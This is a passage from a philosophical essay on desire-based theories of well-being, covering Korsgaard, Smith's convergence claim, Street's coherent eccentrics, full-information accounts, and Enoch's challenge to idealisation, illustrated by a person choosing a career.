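In Frankfurt's account, Maya finds out which of her desires she wants to act on. In Korsgaard's, she asks whether impressing people is a reason to choose a career, and she can't answer just by noticing how strongly she dislikes her vanity. She might ask whether she would let the same consideration decide where she lives or whom she marries, and conclude that she wouldn't. She has then adopted a rule, which she would break by picking a flat next month for its fashionable postcode. This makes Korsgaard's test more than a report of desire, since a report would only be out of date if she later wanted something different.

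Yet a person can pass the first three steps with terrible principles. The philosopher G. A. Cohen, in a reply that Korsgaard included in the book, imagined a Mafioso who lives by a code of strength and honour. When he is tempted to spare someone the code tells him to kill, he reflects, remembers who he is, and despises his weakness. Korsgaard answered that the Mafioso is in a sense obliged to follow his code, but that he also has a deeper obligation to give it up, which he would discover if he kept reflecting until he recognised the value of his humanity.

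So the case against the Mafioso rests on the last two steps, and the fifth is hard to accept. Korsgaard compares reasons with the meanings of words, which nobody can keep entirely private. If you shout at me to stop hurting you, I can't hear your words as mere noise. That seems right, but I can understand that your pain gives you a reason to want me to stop without agreeing that it gives me a reason to stop. The Mafioso presumably understands his victims very well, since extortion depends on knowing what people fear.

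### Coherence as a requirement of reason

The Australian philosopher Michael Smith hoped to reach moral conclusions without first asking people to value humanity. His book *The Moral Problem* (1994) addresses a puzzle he had already described in his contribution to the symposium *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston 1989). Moral judgements seem both to express beliefs and to motivate people. But if motivation needs desire, and no belief guarantees a desire, it is unclear how they can do both. Smith's answer was that a judgement about what I have reason to do is a belief about what I would want if I were fully rational. If I believe that I would then want to do something, but I still don't want to do it, I am irrational by my own standards.

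*Do the desires of rational agents converge?* (Sobel, 1999) sets out what Smith meant by full rationality. A fully rational person has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones, and deliberates correctly. Smith took these conditions from the philosopher Bernard Williams, who held that deliberation includes using one's imagination and working out what one's aims involve, such as what would make an evening entertaining. Smith added that the person must not be depressed or apathetic, and must want their desires as a whole to be coherent and justified.

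Making desires cohere can add new desires as well as remove conflicts. Suppose a man wants to help his brother, an old colleague and the woman next door whenever they are in trouble, but has no wish to help the new family across the road. A general desire to help people in trouble would unify these three desires and give him a fourth, to help the family. Smith thought that reason tends to lead people to general, unified desires, much as it leads scientists to general laws. But the man could also unify his desires by wanting to help only those who have helped him, which would exclude the new family. Hills (2008), in *Why Prefer a System of Desires?*, denies that rational deliberation requires people to make their desires systematic at all. Even if it does, that requirement doesn't settle which system the man should adopt.

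### Would rational people want the same things?

Smith made the stronger claim that all fully rational agents would converge in their desires, meaning that different people's idealised preferences would agree. He thought that without this convergence nobody would have any reasons for action. He argued that if people's rational desires depended on what they happened to want at the start, those desires would be arbitrary and so couldn't justify anything.

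Smith meant convergence among all possible agents, not just actual ones. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024), he explains why by imagining a world in which everyone wants only as much pleasure as possible. Their agreement would still be an accident, because in some other possible world everyone would agree on something else.

Sobel asks what rational agents would have to agree about. If you and I both want you to have the larger slice of cake, we want the same outcome. If each of us wants the larger slice for himself, our desires conflict in practice, but we want the same kind of thing. Smith meant this second kind of agreement. It also matters how specific the agreement is. Two people may both want to listen to music, though only one wants to hear the Rolling Stones' *Exile on Main Street* very loud. A defender of convergence who responds to every disagreement by describing the desires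 more vaguely will probably find a description that fits everybody, but it won't be very interesting.

Tastes look like a counterexample, because it is hard to believe that full rationality would make everyone prefer beer to wine. Smith answered that a person's tastes are part of their circumstances. He prefers beer, but he can agree that someone who prefers wine has a reason to visit a bar with good wine. Sobel thinks this works well for tastes but not for what Allan Gibbard calls ideals, which people hold even for circumstances in which they would want something else. Gibbard dislikes spinach but is willing to eat it if he comes to like it, whereas he wants not to be cruel even if he comes to want to be.

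For full convergence, rational agents would therefore have to agree about which preferences are mere tastes, and about all their ideals, personal as well as moral. Sobel notes that some people want to dress fashionably even if they stop caring how they look, while others treat fashion as a taste. People can have such personal ideals without thinking that anyone who lacks them is immoral or irrational.

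Sobel also denies that reasons require convergence. People with different desires can still discuss what one of them has reason to do, as they can discuss what red wine does to someone's body. His preference for chocolate ice cream may be arbitrary, since he could be perfectly rational without it, but it still gives him a reason to choose chocolate. Smith's view has the very implausible implication that if some possible rational being failed to converge with the rest of us, Sobel would have no reason to choose a flavour he likes over one that disgusts him, or to avoid pain.

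Noggle (1999), in *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, helps explain why convergence can still seem attractive. Once we talk of correcting mistaken desires, we easily think of them as beliefs, and we expect people who correct their beliefs to end up agreeing. But what makes one person well off may do nothing for another, even though the same things are true for both. This is a good reply about what is good for a person, but it is less effective about morality, which was Smith's original concern, because many people do expect the wrongness of cruelty to be the same for everyone.

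Smith's evidence for convergence was that moral argument tends to produce agreement, including on questions that once seemed impossible to settle. Sobel replies that much of this agreement came about through force, false beliefs, religious authority or the charm of whoever was arguing. It also arose largely among people who already shared an upbringing and a moral vocabulary. To support his claim, Smith needed to produce historical cases in which people from radically different cultures came to agree because of good arguments and accurate information. Sobel doesn't show that there are no such cases.

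Smith now accepts that his argument failed, because ideal reasoners who make their beliefs and desires coherent may not come to agree. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, evidently modelled on Singer and Scanlon. Each examines the other's premises carefully, finds grounds for rejecting them, and makes his own beliefs and desires fit together. Shinger becomes a utilitarian, while Shcanlon concludes that morality depends on principles people could agree to. To say that one of them had reasoned badly, Smith would need to know which premises deserve belief. But he had hoped to learn what is desirable from what ideal reasoners agree on, so he can't use facts about what is desirable to decide who counts as an ideal reasoner.

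Smith has since argued for a narrower convergence, based on what it is to be an agent. He thinks we can rank agents by how well they do what agents do, just as we can rank parasites by how well they live off their hosts. The best agents do what they have most reason to do, and do it robustly, so that they would still have done it if things had been slightly different. Their own later desires and other people can both interfere with this. Smith concludes that ideal agents would want everyone to have the ability to learn about the world and satisfy their desires, and would want not to interfere with anyone's use of that ability, though they could differ about much else.

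This would avoid the trouble with ice cream, but there seems to be a gap in it. A burglar would be a more secure agent if nobody interfered with him, but it doesn't follow that interfering with householders makes him a worse agent. Smith closes the gap by supposing that ideal agents live only among other ideal agents, and by counting anyone who lacks the desire not to interfere as open to criticism. He argues that we should prefer this conception of an ideal agent because agents who fit it are more robust. The burglar can reply that robustness is good to have once he knows what his reasons are, but is an odd basis for working out what they are.

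### Coherent eccentrics

Philosophers have invented strange characters to test the idea that a person's reasons depend on their own attitudes. John Rawls imagined an intelligent man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass in parks and on lawns, and who earns his living by solving mathematical problems. Gibbard imagined a perfectly coherent Caligula who aims only to make other people suffer. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the usual way, except those that will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild pain on any other day. Critics say these people plainly have reasons to live differently, so reasons can't depend on coherent attitudes alone.

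Sharon Street took the opposite view in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). She calls such characters ideally coherent eccentrics, and thinks they seem absurd largely because we carelessly picture an ordinary man with one bizarre desire added, which would conflict with his ordinary desires. A human Caligula would probably fear revenge, like some people and want their trust. A Caligula with no such concerns would be more like a visitor from another planet. Street thinks that once we have imagined him properly, we can accept that he has no reason to stop, though we would have every reason to stop him.

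Whether the man who is indifferent to future Tuesdays seems incoherent or foolish depends on how he feels when Tuesday comes. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) reports that Street considers a version in which his preferences change at midnight, so that on Tuesday he bitterly regrets booking the operation. His Monday and Tuesday selves are then effectively in conflict, and it is no longer clear that he is coherent. Smith's new account would also criticise him, because on Monday he interferes with what he will want on Tuesday. But if he doesn't mind the pain on Tuesday either, it is doubtful that he is in agony at all, and his indifference looks much less foolish.

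Street's eccentrics are a serious problem for Smith's original claim. He needed all possible agents to converge, so a single possible exception would refute him. Requiring desires to be general and unified doesn't explain why the grass counter and Caligula would come to want the same things. Street accepts that what matters is contingent in this way. People who find that intolerable need a requirement beyond coherence.

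### Thin and comprehensive coherence

Bosanquet had such a requirement, because he asked for comprehensiveness as well as consistency. Neither Smith nor Street makes the comparison that follows.

As the jigsaw enthusiast showed, someone who cares about too little can still pass a test for conflict alone. Smith also asks for unity and generality, but the grass counter does well on both, since his single desire unifies everything he does. Coherence in this sense can be called thin. Bosanquet's comprehensive coherence also requires that a person's interests fully occupy their capacity to care.

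Whether this excludes the grass counter depends on what he is capable of caring about. Suppose he used to enjoy chess and his sister's company, and would enjoy them again if he spent a week away from lawns. Then counting leaves much of his capacity to care unused, and Bosanquet can say that he has not found his ultimate interest. But suppose he has never been able to care about anything except grass, even mathematics, since people can be good at things they don't care about. Then counting uses all the capacity he has. Bosanquet could still say that a larger mind would lead a more valuable life, but that gives this man no reason to stop counting.

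Cruelty is harder to exclude. A human Caligula who cares about nothing but suffering fails Bosanquet's test because his interests are narrow. But a tyrant might also love music, horses, architecture and a few old friends, and have someone tortured every week for his own amusement. Giving up the torture would leave him with one interest fewer, so if it conflicts with nothing else he cares about, comprehensiveness seems to count in favour of keeping it.

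Bosanquet would reply, as he might about the cheerful swindler, that we have left out the victims, whose wishes can't be harmonised with the tyrant's. But if the tyrant doesn't care what his victims want, their wishes create no conflict among his own desires, and he can ask why he should take them into account.

A more promising reply is that, to enjoy his cruelty, the tyrant may have had to deaden his sympathy for his victims, though he still feels sympathy for his friends and his horses. If so, he has ended a conflict by getting rid of one side of it, whereas Bosanquet preferred to find room for both. Bosanquet can therefore object to many cruel people on this ground, but not to a tyrant who never felt any sympathy for his victims.

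## Whether anyone could be fully informed about possible lives

The tyrant may never have felt sympathy because he has never grasped what his victims go through, but someone with no capacity for sympathy may be unable to grasp it. Norlin (1995), reviewing an article by the American philosopher Connie Rosati, describes a person who freely points out her friends' faults without sharing their discomfort. To comprehend that discomfort fully, an informed version of her would have to empathise with them. If she has no empathy, she would need new emotional capacities as well as information, and might end up as changed as Hobhouse's John Jones would have to be.

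Full-information theories require a great deal of this kind of knowledge. On such a theory, the best career for Maya is the one she would prefer if she knew what each of her possible lives would be like. In the late 1980s and the 1990s, several philosophers argued that nobody could know this, however clever they were and however long they had. They seem to be right that nobody can know it fully. But a person can often learn enough to rank some lives above others, though probably not enough to rank them all.

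### Living one life after another

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, called the approach unworkable. He considered two models of how a person could learn what their possible lives are like.

On the report model, Maya learns about possible lives from descriptions. A description can tell her how many evenings a barrister works, but people learn some things only by going through them. Shemmer makes a similar point about choosing between two films. Besides having and understanding information about the films, you need to know how they would affect you, and for that you have to watch them. If so, the same presumably applies to spending thirty years in a school.

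On the experiential model, Maya lives each life herself. In the serial version, she remembers her earlier lives while living the later ones, and these memories change what the later ones are like. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, recalls his own example of first kisses. Someone who has already had many kisses can't find out what another one would have been like as their first.

Ignorance of the alternatives can also be part of a life. Suppose that in one of her possible lives, Maya moves to a small island at twenty, keeps sheep, and never finds out what she would have been like in court. If she lives that life after forty years as a barrister, she will either miss the arguments or be glad to be rid of them, and the islander would feel neither. If she lives on the island first, the same problem affects her life as a barrister, because she will remember the island.

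In the amnesia version, she forgets each life before she starts the next, and all her memories return at the end. Her earlier lives no longer affect how she experiences the later ones, but she still has to compare them. She remembers thinking, as an islander, that ambition was silly and, as a barrister, that people who moved to islands were running away. She can know what both lives were like and still not know which opinion should count for more, or whether she should judge as the nineteen-year-old she was before she lived any of them.

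Sobel also worried that such a being might go mad, or might find the actual person so limited that she would wish that person dead. A defender can stipulate that informed Maya stays calm and bears actual Maya no ill will, but these requirements, though reasonable for an adviser, aren't kinds of information.

Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's diagnosis that the limitations full information would remove "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value" things as we do. This seems right about careers, since someone who can have only one or two approaches the choice differently from someone who has already tried four hundred.

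Sobel later became more hopeful, and defended subjectivism in his book *From Valuing to Value* (2017). The philosopher Ben Bramble, who considers the 1994 argument the most serious objection to subjectivism in thirty years, describes two replies from a new postscript to the paper. One is that a series of pairwise comparisons might be enough, so no one person would have to appreciate every life. Maya could compare being a criminal barrister with being a family barrister, then that with being a solicitor, and continue in small steps until she reached the island. At each step, one person could probably appreciate both lives.

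But different versions of Maya would make these comparisons. Call three of the lives A, B and C, and suppose that the judges of the three pairs reach these verdicts:

B ≻ A, C ≻ B, A ≻ C.

Even if each judge is consistent, their combined verdicts can form a cycle, so that no life ranks best. Sobel would need a reason to expect that this won't happen. Bramble doubts, more generally, that comparing pairs would produce a reasonably detailed ranking.

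The other reply is to score each life separately by the extent to which the person's preferences are satisfied within it, for example 74 per cent. Nobody then has to know what two lives are like. But Bramble asks how someone's preferences about their own life could carry authority if they know little about the other lives they might have led. The scoring also favours people who want very little. The man who counts blades of grass might score 100 per cent, ahead of almost everyone who wants a career, a family and a garden.

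### One point of view on many lives

Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, thinks people are drawn to the ideal of a "birds-eye point of view" from which one person could take in all the points of view they would have in their possible lives. She doubts that the idea makes sense.

Norlin argues that choosing between lives is unlike choosing between liquorice and peach ice cream, because eating liquorice ice cream doesn't give anyone new tastes. Someone deciding whether to become attentive and sympathetic or to stay stubbornly insensitive is also deciding which of their capacities for feeling to develop and which to stifle. Only a certain sort of person can fully appreciate either life. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to be such a chameleon that she would have no personality of her own with which to prefer one.

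Norlin objects that Rosati shows only that such an adviser is very hard to imagine, not that one is impossible. Good novelists do something similar on a smaller scale. George Eliot wrote convincingly about generous and selfish people, and plainly had her own opinion of them. But another novelist might understand the same characters equally well and be more patient with the selfish ones. If understanding a life leaves the adviser's personality intact, the verdict depends partly on that personality, and defenders of the theory have to say whose personality the adviser should have.

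The obvious answer is that Maya's judge should have Maya's. *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* (Beaulieu, 1997) defends full information against Rosati, partly by treating a person's ideals as part of what motivates them. A tactless man who already wishes he were more considerate would bring that wish to the comparison, and his informed self could judge by it. But this doesn't help a man whose ideals conflict, or who has never thought about tact.

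In a note, Rosati mentions that Allan Gibbard, following Sidgwick and others, thinks the problem of comparing different people's well-being arises just as much within one person. If Maya the islander and Maya the barrister care about different things, it may be no easier to say which is better off than if they were two different people.

### How much information is enough

Perhaps people don't need full information. Norlin points out that Rosati's arguments don't affect a theory that asks only for what a person is capable of knowing, and suggests that Rosati might accept such a theory. In his later article, Sobel says that Williams required only that a person have no false beliefs, and Lewis only that their powers of imagination be completely accurate. Sobel still accepted that it would damage full-information accounts if nobody could accurately foresee every option, but he thought some informed-desire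 account remained the most plausible theory of well-being available.

The cases that make information seem important usually involve very little of it. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, gives several. When thirsty, he would stop wanting to drink the liquid in a glass if he learned that it was poison. He would stop wanting to see a man hanged if he learned that the man was the defence attorney and not the accused. He would also be less keen to give up philosophy and become a lifeguard if he learned that lifeguards earn even less than philosophers. In each case one fact is enough to change his preference, and he could learn it without experiencing many different lives.

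But Loeb argues that two intuitions lie behind these theories, and that no single theory accommodates both. Roughly, the intuitions are that a person's good should be able to motivate that person, and that better-informed desires should be better guides to it. These could conflict, because the more Maya learns, the less her desires may resemble those of the nineteen-year-old who has to choose. If she stops learning early, she may miss a fact that would have changed her mind. She would have missed one if she had corrected only her belief about barristers' pay.

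A person could stop learning about her possible lives when anything else she might find out would be unlikely to change her choice. This is sensible advice, but as a definition of her good it would be circular or incomplete, because it refers to what she would choose if she knew more, which the definition was supposed to do without.

### Vivid pictures

Maya still has to bring even a modest amount of information to mind somehow. Sidgwick and Brandt wanted people to imagine the facts vividly. Velleman objected that there is no single most vivid way to represent a fact, because its effect on someone depends on the medium, such as words, pictures or numbers.

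Suppose one of the jobs Maya is considering has a ninety-minute commute each way. She can think of the commute as a number, as a line on a map, or by picturing herself on a freezing platform in January, hearing that her train is cancelled. All three representations may be accurate, but they will put her off to different degrees. If the best representation is the one that affects her most, a film made to manipulate her could qualify. The best representation might instead be the one that gives the commute the weight it deserves, but then she needs to know that weight before she can use the test.

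Sobel suggests a partial answer, since he thinks idealisation should give people an accurate impression of what an option would be like for them. On this view, the best picture of the journey is the one that feels most like making it. This works for the freezing platform, but many facts don't feel like anything. A one-in-five-thousand chance of a serious accident on the way to work is more frightening when illustrated with a photograph than when written as a decimal.

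In *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), Gibbard gives cases in which vivid knowledge seems to impair a person without guiding them. A man who pictures in detail what is going on inside the other guests' stomachs may be too disgusted to enjoy dinner with them, though he has learned nothing that counts against dinner parties. A civil servant may stay honest partly because he doesn't dwell on everything that bribes could buy him. If he pictured it all, he might give in, but that hardly shows taking bribes would be rational.

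Railton's formula handles the dinner case fairly well. The informed guest may feel sick, but he can still want his actual self to enjoy the meal and think about something else. The civil servant is a harder case, because vivid pictures of wealth may corrupt the adviser as well. Railton could reply, as he could about the swindler, that taking the bribes might be good for the man but still wrong. Alternatively, one could ask the civil servant to picture just as vividly what would happen if he were caught, including his daughter reading about him in the newspaper. But if Velleman is right, there may be no fact about when the two pictures are equally vivid.

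### Choices that change the chooser

The American philosopher L. A. Paul raises a related problem for ordinary people in *Transformative Experience* (2014). She imagines that you have the chance to become a vampire. Your friends who have done it are delighted, but they say you can't understand until you try. Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches you something you couldn't have learned without having it, and personally transformative if it changes what you care about most. Having a first child may do both. If so, a couple can't decide whether to have one by imagining what it would be like and asking whether they would enjoy it.

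The couple can ask parents, but those people have changed too. A father who says he wouldn't swap his daughter for anything is judging by preferences he acquired by having her. Paul suggests that people can instead decide whether they want to discover what their new life and new preferences would be like. The couple could then choose without a forecast, but they would be answering a different question from which life would be better for them.

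The couple's ignorance doesn't show that there is no answer to that question. A change in their preferences is more troubling, because a subjectivist needs those preferences to make one life better than another. Bykvist, in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, imagines that you are thinking of getting married. You know that you will wish you were single if you marry, and wish you had a spouse if you don't. Write M for being married and U for being unmarried:

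if you marry, U ≻ M; if you don't, M ≻ U.

You know all this in advance, so more information won't help. The choice to have children often produces the opposite pattern, in which parents are glad they had children and people without children are glad they didn't. In those cases, you would endorse whichever life you chose.

Sidgwick avoided this problem by asking what someone would want now, before either life has changed them. This gives a single answer, provided that foreseeing the two lives wouldn't change the person's present preferences. But it gives a great deal of authority to whatever the person happens to care about when they decide.

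### The order in which experience arrives

A person's present preferences also depend on what has happened to them and in what order. Suppose Maya spends one year working in a school and another in a barristers' chambers. The first year affects her habits more because she has never had a job before. If she starts at the school, she gets used to talking to people all day and later finds the chambers lonely. If she starts at the chambers, she gets used to following a thought to its end and later finds the school full of interruptions.

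Let t stand for her taste for company, which starts at 0. She prefers teaching if t is positive and the bar if t is negative. The first year moves t by 2 and the second by 1:

- School, then chambers: 0 + 2 − 1 = +1, so teacher ≻ barrister.
- Chambers, then school: 0 − 2 + 1 = −1, so barrister ≻ teacher.

Both versions of Maya have done the same two jobs and learned the same facts about them, but they rank the jobs in opposite orders. Neither holds a false belief. Each can correctly say that the other prefers her career only out of habit.

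One might reply that she should keep alternating until the order stops mattering. Whether this would work depends on how her habits harden. If each year moves her half as far as the year before, and she begins at the school, then t approaches

2 − 1 + ½ − ¼ + … = 4/3.

If she begins at the chambers, t approaches −4/3, and further experience will never make the two versions converge. If every year moved her equally far, she would return to 0 after an equal number of years in each job, wherever she began.

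Bosanquet can respond to the disagreement by saying that one of the careers would occupy more of Maya's capacity to care, and that the version of her who prefers the other is mistaken. But the two years have also changed what she is able to care about, so the capacity he would measure may depend on whether she went to the school or the chambers first. A later theorist who identifies Maya's good with her corrected preference has no separate measure to appeal to, and has to say which order counts or admit that there are two answers.

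### Many idealised selves

In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) worries that such divergence may persist however far the correction goes. Velleman had already given one reason to expect it. People would need considerably altered minds to know everything, and many different alterations would be enough. One altered Maya might have a much larger memory, while another might feel less strongly, and the two might want different things.

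Carlsmith had been inclined to accept that what is valuable relative to a person is whatever an idealised version of them would value. But he thinks a fully informed version of himself would be more like a god than a slightly more experienced human. He imagines one, called galaxy Joe, with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe's ideal world is full of complicated patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirrors. He can barely explain their appeal, and he says they probably aren't conscious. The actual Carlsmith could create a world of happy puppies instead. Carlsmith would agree with galaxy Joe if he went through the process that produced him, but that alone doesn't show galaxy Joe is right, since people also come to agree with whoever brainwashes them.

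He also gives a more ordinary example. Suppose a certain novel regularly turns altruists into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or logical errors. An altruist who learns this may see the book as brainwashing, while knowing that he would see it as a revelation after reading it. A theorist who wants the altruist to be fully informed has to decide whether the altruist should read it.

Carlsmith looks for a way to pick out the right idealisation process. Full information seems the best candidate if we ignore what the person thinks, but knowing all the facts doesn't settle how to resolve conflicts between the things he cares about. We could use whatever process he actually favours, but he may favour several, or favour one that would leave him permanently deceived. We could use the process he would favour after idealisation, but then we need to know which idealisation. A man brainwashed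 into caring only about paperclips may well approve of having been brainwashed. Longer reflection doesn't solve the problem either. If the standard is what ten copies of Carlsmith would conclude after thinking for a thousand years, he can still ask why it isn't a hundred copies and a billion years.

A commenter on the essay proposed moving in small steps, with each improved self approving the next, but admitted that this soon loses its value once the most obvious problems are fixed. It also doesn't remove path dependence, since Maya could approve of each of her two years beforehand and still end up with opposite rankings depending on their order.

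Carlsmith takes seriously the possibility that all reasonable processes eventually produce much the same result, but he doesn't count on it. He points out that vagueness is often harmless, since some people are bald even though nobody can say exactly how little hair a bald person must have. He also doubts that many of his plausible idealised selves would want to spend their lives eating bricks. If none would, then spending his life that way would be a mistake, however much they disagree about everything else.

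### What every correction agrees on

This last reply needs much less agreement than convergence does. Call a correction admissible if a theorist has no good reason to exclude it, and let K be the set of admissible corrections. One can then say that

X is better than Y for Maya if and only if she prefers X to Y after every correction in K.

Suppose that K contains only her two orders of experience, and that these produce the following rankings:

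| Order | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| School, then chambers | Teacher | Barrister | Marine biologist |
| Chambers, then school | Barrister | Teacher | Marine biologist |

Teaching and the bar are both better for her than marine biology, but neither is better than the other. The agreed ranking can't be circular unless the separate rankings are. If every correction puts X above Y and Y above Z, then every consistent correction also puts X above Z.

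Teaching and the bar are not exactly equal, either. If they were, an extra £50 a year for teachers would make teaching better. But the Maya who began at the chambers would still prefer the bar, so the two corrections would still lead to different preferences. On this view, when the ranking doesn't settle which of two careers is better, actual Maya can choose either without making a mistake about her own good. This is sensible for many career choices, and a theory of well-being that ranked every possible life would probably claim too much.

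The main drawback is that one unusual correction can block almost any conclusion. Suppose that Maya would prefer marine biology to everything else if she first spent a perfect summer counting puffins. If that order of experiences is admissible, she can no longer learn anything about the three careers from the agreed ranking. A theorist may want to exclude that order, but can't do so on the ground that it would lead her to the wrong career, because the corrections are supposed to determine which career is wrong.

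Going by what most corrections support, instead of what all of them support, requires a way to count corrections. It isn't clear, for example, whether a summer with puffins and a summer with seals would count as two corrections or one.

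## Why the corrected preference should count for more

Suppose that every admissible correction puts teaching above marine biology for Maya, but the actual Maya still wants to be a marine biologist. She may accept that better-informed versions of her would rather teach, and still ask why their preference should outrank hers when she is the one who will have to do the job. The philosopher David Enoch argued in *Why Idealize?* (2005) that nobody who thinks preferences make things good for people can give her the usual answer, which is that better-informed preferences are more reliable.

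### Enoch's challenge

Enoch compares a preference with a watch. It makes sense to charge a watch's battery, clean its mechanism and read its dial in good light because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch made it ten o'clock by pointing to ten, a flat battery wouldn't matter. Sobel, who defends idealisation against Enoch, quotes him as saying that in such a case "whatever the reading would be, that would be the right reading".

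There are two ways to explain why Maya's informed preferences match what is good for her:

- Tracking: teaching is good for Maya, and that is why she would prefer it if she were well informed.
- Making: Maya would prefer teaching if she were well informed, and that is why it is good for her.

If informed preferences track value, Maya has the same reason to trust hers as she has to trust a clean watch. But subjectivists think that informed preferences make things valuable. This is why Carlsmith includes the word "because" in his definition of their view in *On the limits of idealized values*. Without it, the definition would also cover people who think that a fully informed person recognises which things are objectively valuable, since their value is among the facts that person knows.

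Enoch concludes that subjectivists face a dilemma. They have a natural reason to count people's actual preferences, but doing so gets many cases wrong, including that of the man who longs for cherry pie and doesn't know about his allergy. Counting corrected preferences gets more cases right, but subjectivists have no reason of their own to make the correction. The philosopher Arthur Ripstein had made a similar complaint. Many corrections are possible, and he thought nobody could choose between them without judging their results by some other standard.

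### Four answers

Enoch considers four reasons a subjectivist might give for idealising. The watch supplies one of them, and he rejects it because it presupposes tracking.

Another reason is that idealised preferences give the right verdicts. Enoch grants this for the sake of argument but thinks it isn't enough, because in principle many different theories could fit all the cases. For example, Maya's grandmother might be so wise and loving that her wishes for Maya matched Maya's good in every detail, but nobody would conclude that those wishes make things good for Maya.

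Sobel finds it unlikely that subjectivists chose their corrections to get the verdicts they wanted. Critics often complain that nobody can tell what a fully informed person would want, and a theorist who was after particular verdicts would have picked something easier to predict. But a theorist can adjust a theory to get one verdict without knowing all the others. They only need to notice that the cherry pie is bad for the man and that information would stop him wanting it.

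The third reason, from Lewis, is that people already try to correct their preferences. When they aren't sure whether something would be good for them, they try to imagine it more fully, and they trust their desires most in matters such as food, where they have usually tried the options. Enoch agrees that people do this, but he thinks they do it because they assume, rightly or wrongly, that there are facts about value to find. If he is right, the practice supports the view that corrected preferences count for more because they track such facts.

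A subjectivist might say that ordinary thought about value is partly mistaken, and offer a replacement that keeps as much of it as possible. Enoch admits that his argument does little harm to this fourth answer. Sobel points out that this is a large concession, because Brandt, Railton, Lewis and Williams all offered their theories at least partly as replacements of this kind. But the answer may not help Maya. If a philosopher proposes that "good for you" should now mean what informed Maya would want for her, she can ask why she should pursue what is good for her in the new sense.

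### Wanting a thing as it really is

Sobel's own defence starts with an example about ice cream. To find out which flavour someone likes best, a careful experimenter might have them rinse their mouth between spoonfuls, make sure they are equally hungry each time, and vary the order in case the first flavour mixes with toothpaste. These precautions are meant to let the taster know what each flavour is really like. The experimenter can take them without any idea which flavour ought to win, and can even run the test blind.

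Sobel thinks information does the same for larger choices. He imagines a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible and that the marriage would fail. The correction helps her see an existing fact about what the marriage would be like. This is an ordinary fact about two people living together, not a fact about value. So the subjectivist can explain why information improves her preference while still holding that her informed preference determines whether the marriage is good for her.

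Sobel adds that her uncorrected desire is in a sense not for that marriage but for the one she imagines, which isn't on offer. He doesn't deny that she wants, in the ordinary sense, to marry the man. He means that her desire doesn't respond to what the marriage is actually like, and that this is what people mean when they say afterwards that they didn't really want something.

This answers Enoch well when a preference rests on a false picture of its object. If a thing is good for someone because she wants it, it matters whether the thing is what she wants. But this answer justifies less correction than many subjectivists make. It gives Maya a reason to find out what barristers do in the evenings. It doesn't explain why she should discount her longing to impress people, since she may picture the impressed faces accurately. Nor does it explain why a man who helps three people in trouble should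 acquire a general desire to help a fourth. So Frankfurt's appeal to endorsement and Smith's appeal to coherence need some other defence.

Sobel's answer also works better for desires a person has than for desires they lack. He gives the example of someone who has never tasted pineapple and doesn't want any, but would love it. Pineapple would presumably be good for them. But they have no mistaken desire for pineapple to correct, so a subjectivist has to explain why a desire they would have but don't should count at all.

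Sobel mentions a different, Humean defence. Desires can't be true or false, but reason can discover facts, so a desire formed with knowledge of all the facts is as well informed by reason as a desire can be. Sobel thinks most subjectivists did not have this defence in mind. Hallvard Lillehammer objected that it relies on the idea of being more rational, which is itself an idea about how people ought to think, and subjectivists usually hope to explain value without assuming any such idea.

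Enoch's reply to Sobel, *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, again starts from the fact that theorists who tie value to our responses rarely let all our actual responses count. Dorsey argued in a lecture at the University of Michigan that both sides had overlooked the very different roles idealisation can play in a subjectivist theory. He thinks subjectivism itself requires idealisation, but not in the form most subjectivists favour.

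Two things a friend might do for Maya show why the role matters. The friend could take her to court for a day, which would give her new material for her preferences. Or the friend could point out that Maya says she values time with her brother and also says she would move anywhere for work, and ask which she means. Maya learns nothing about the world from this question, but she may work out what her own outlook is. A subjectivist who wants to defer to that outlook has a reason to want the muddle removed, because until then there is no clear outlook to defer to. This reason doesn't settle which statement Maya should give up, but it supports some correction without relying on the watch.

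### Counting what people actually want

Other philosophers think subjectivists should stop correcting preferences altogether. Murphy (1999), in *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, observes that defenders of desire theories had come to agree that actual desires don't determine a person's well-being. He disagrees, and argues that the usual reasons for appealing to better-informed desires instead are inadequate.

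This position seems rash at first. According to Heathwood, quite a few writers regard defective desires as a decisive objection to theories that count actual desires, and Robert Adams calls them the theory's gravest disadvantage. But its defenders have more to say about mistakes than one might expect.

Many mistakes are only about how to get what we want. In an example from Bernard Williams, a man wants a gin and tonic and is about to drink a glass of petrol, which he takes for gin. If he drinks it, he won't get what he wanted. We can say this without asking what he would want if he knew more, because his actual desire is for gin. The philosopher Donald Hubin extends the point to people who get what they thought they wanted and find it disappointing. He takes their disappointment as a sign that they never wanted it for its own sake.

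The cherry pie is harder, because the man may want the taste for its own sake and will get it. A theorist of actual desires can answer that he also has other desires. Heathwood notes that most desire theorists think it is better to satisfy a stronger desire and worse to frustrate one. Suppose the man's desire for the pie has a strength of 4. If he eats it, he will spend the evening struggling to breathe and will miss his daughter's concert, and he wants to breathe comfortably with a strength of 10 and to hear her sing with a strength of 6. These numbers are invented, but they show how the reply works:

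- He eats the pie: +4 − 10 − 6 = −12.
- He refuses it: −4 + 10 + 6 = +12.

So the pie does him some good, as it might seem to while he is chewing, but eating it is much worse for him overall. The theory implies what his informed self would conclude, using only desires that he has or will have. It can also handle the pineapple case, provided the theorist counts what the person will want once the pineapple is in their mouth.

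### Attraction and the disposition to act

Adding up desires in this way has its own problem. Derek Parfit imagined giving someone an addictive drug and a lifetime's free supply. Every morning she wakes with an extremely strong desire for an injection, which she satisfies at once. The injection is neither pleasant nor painful. Her total of satisfied desires goes up every day, but it is hard to believe that Parfit has made her better off.

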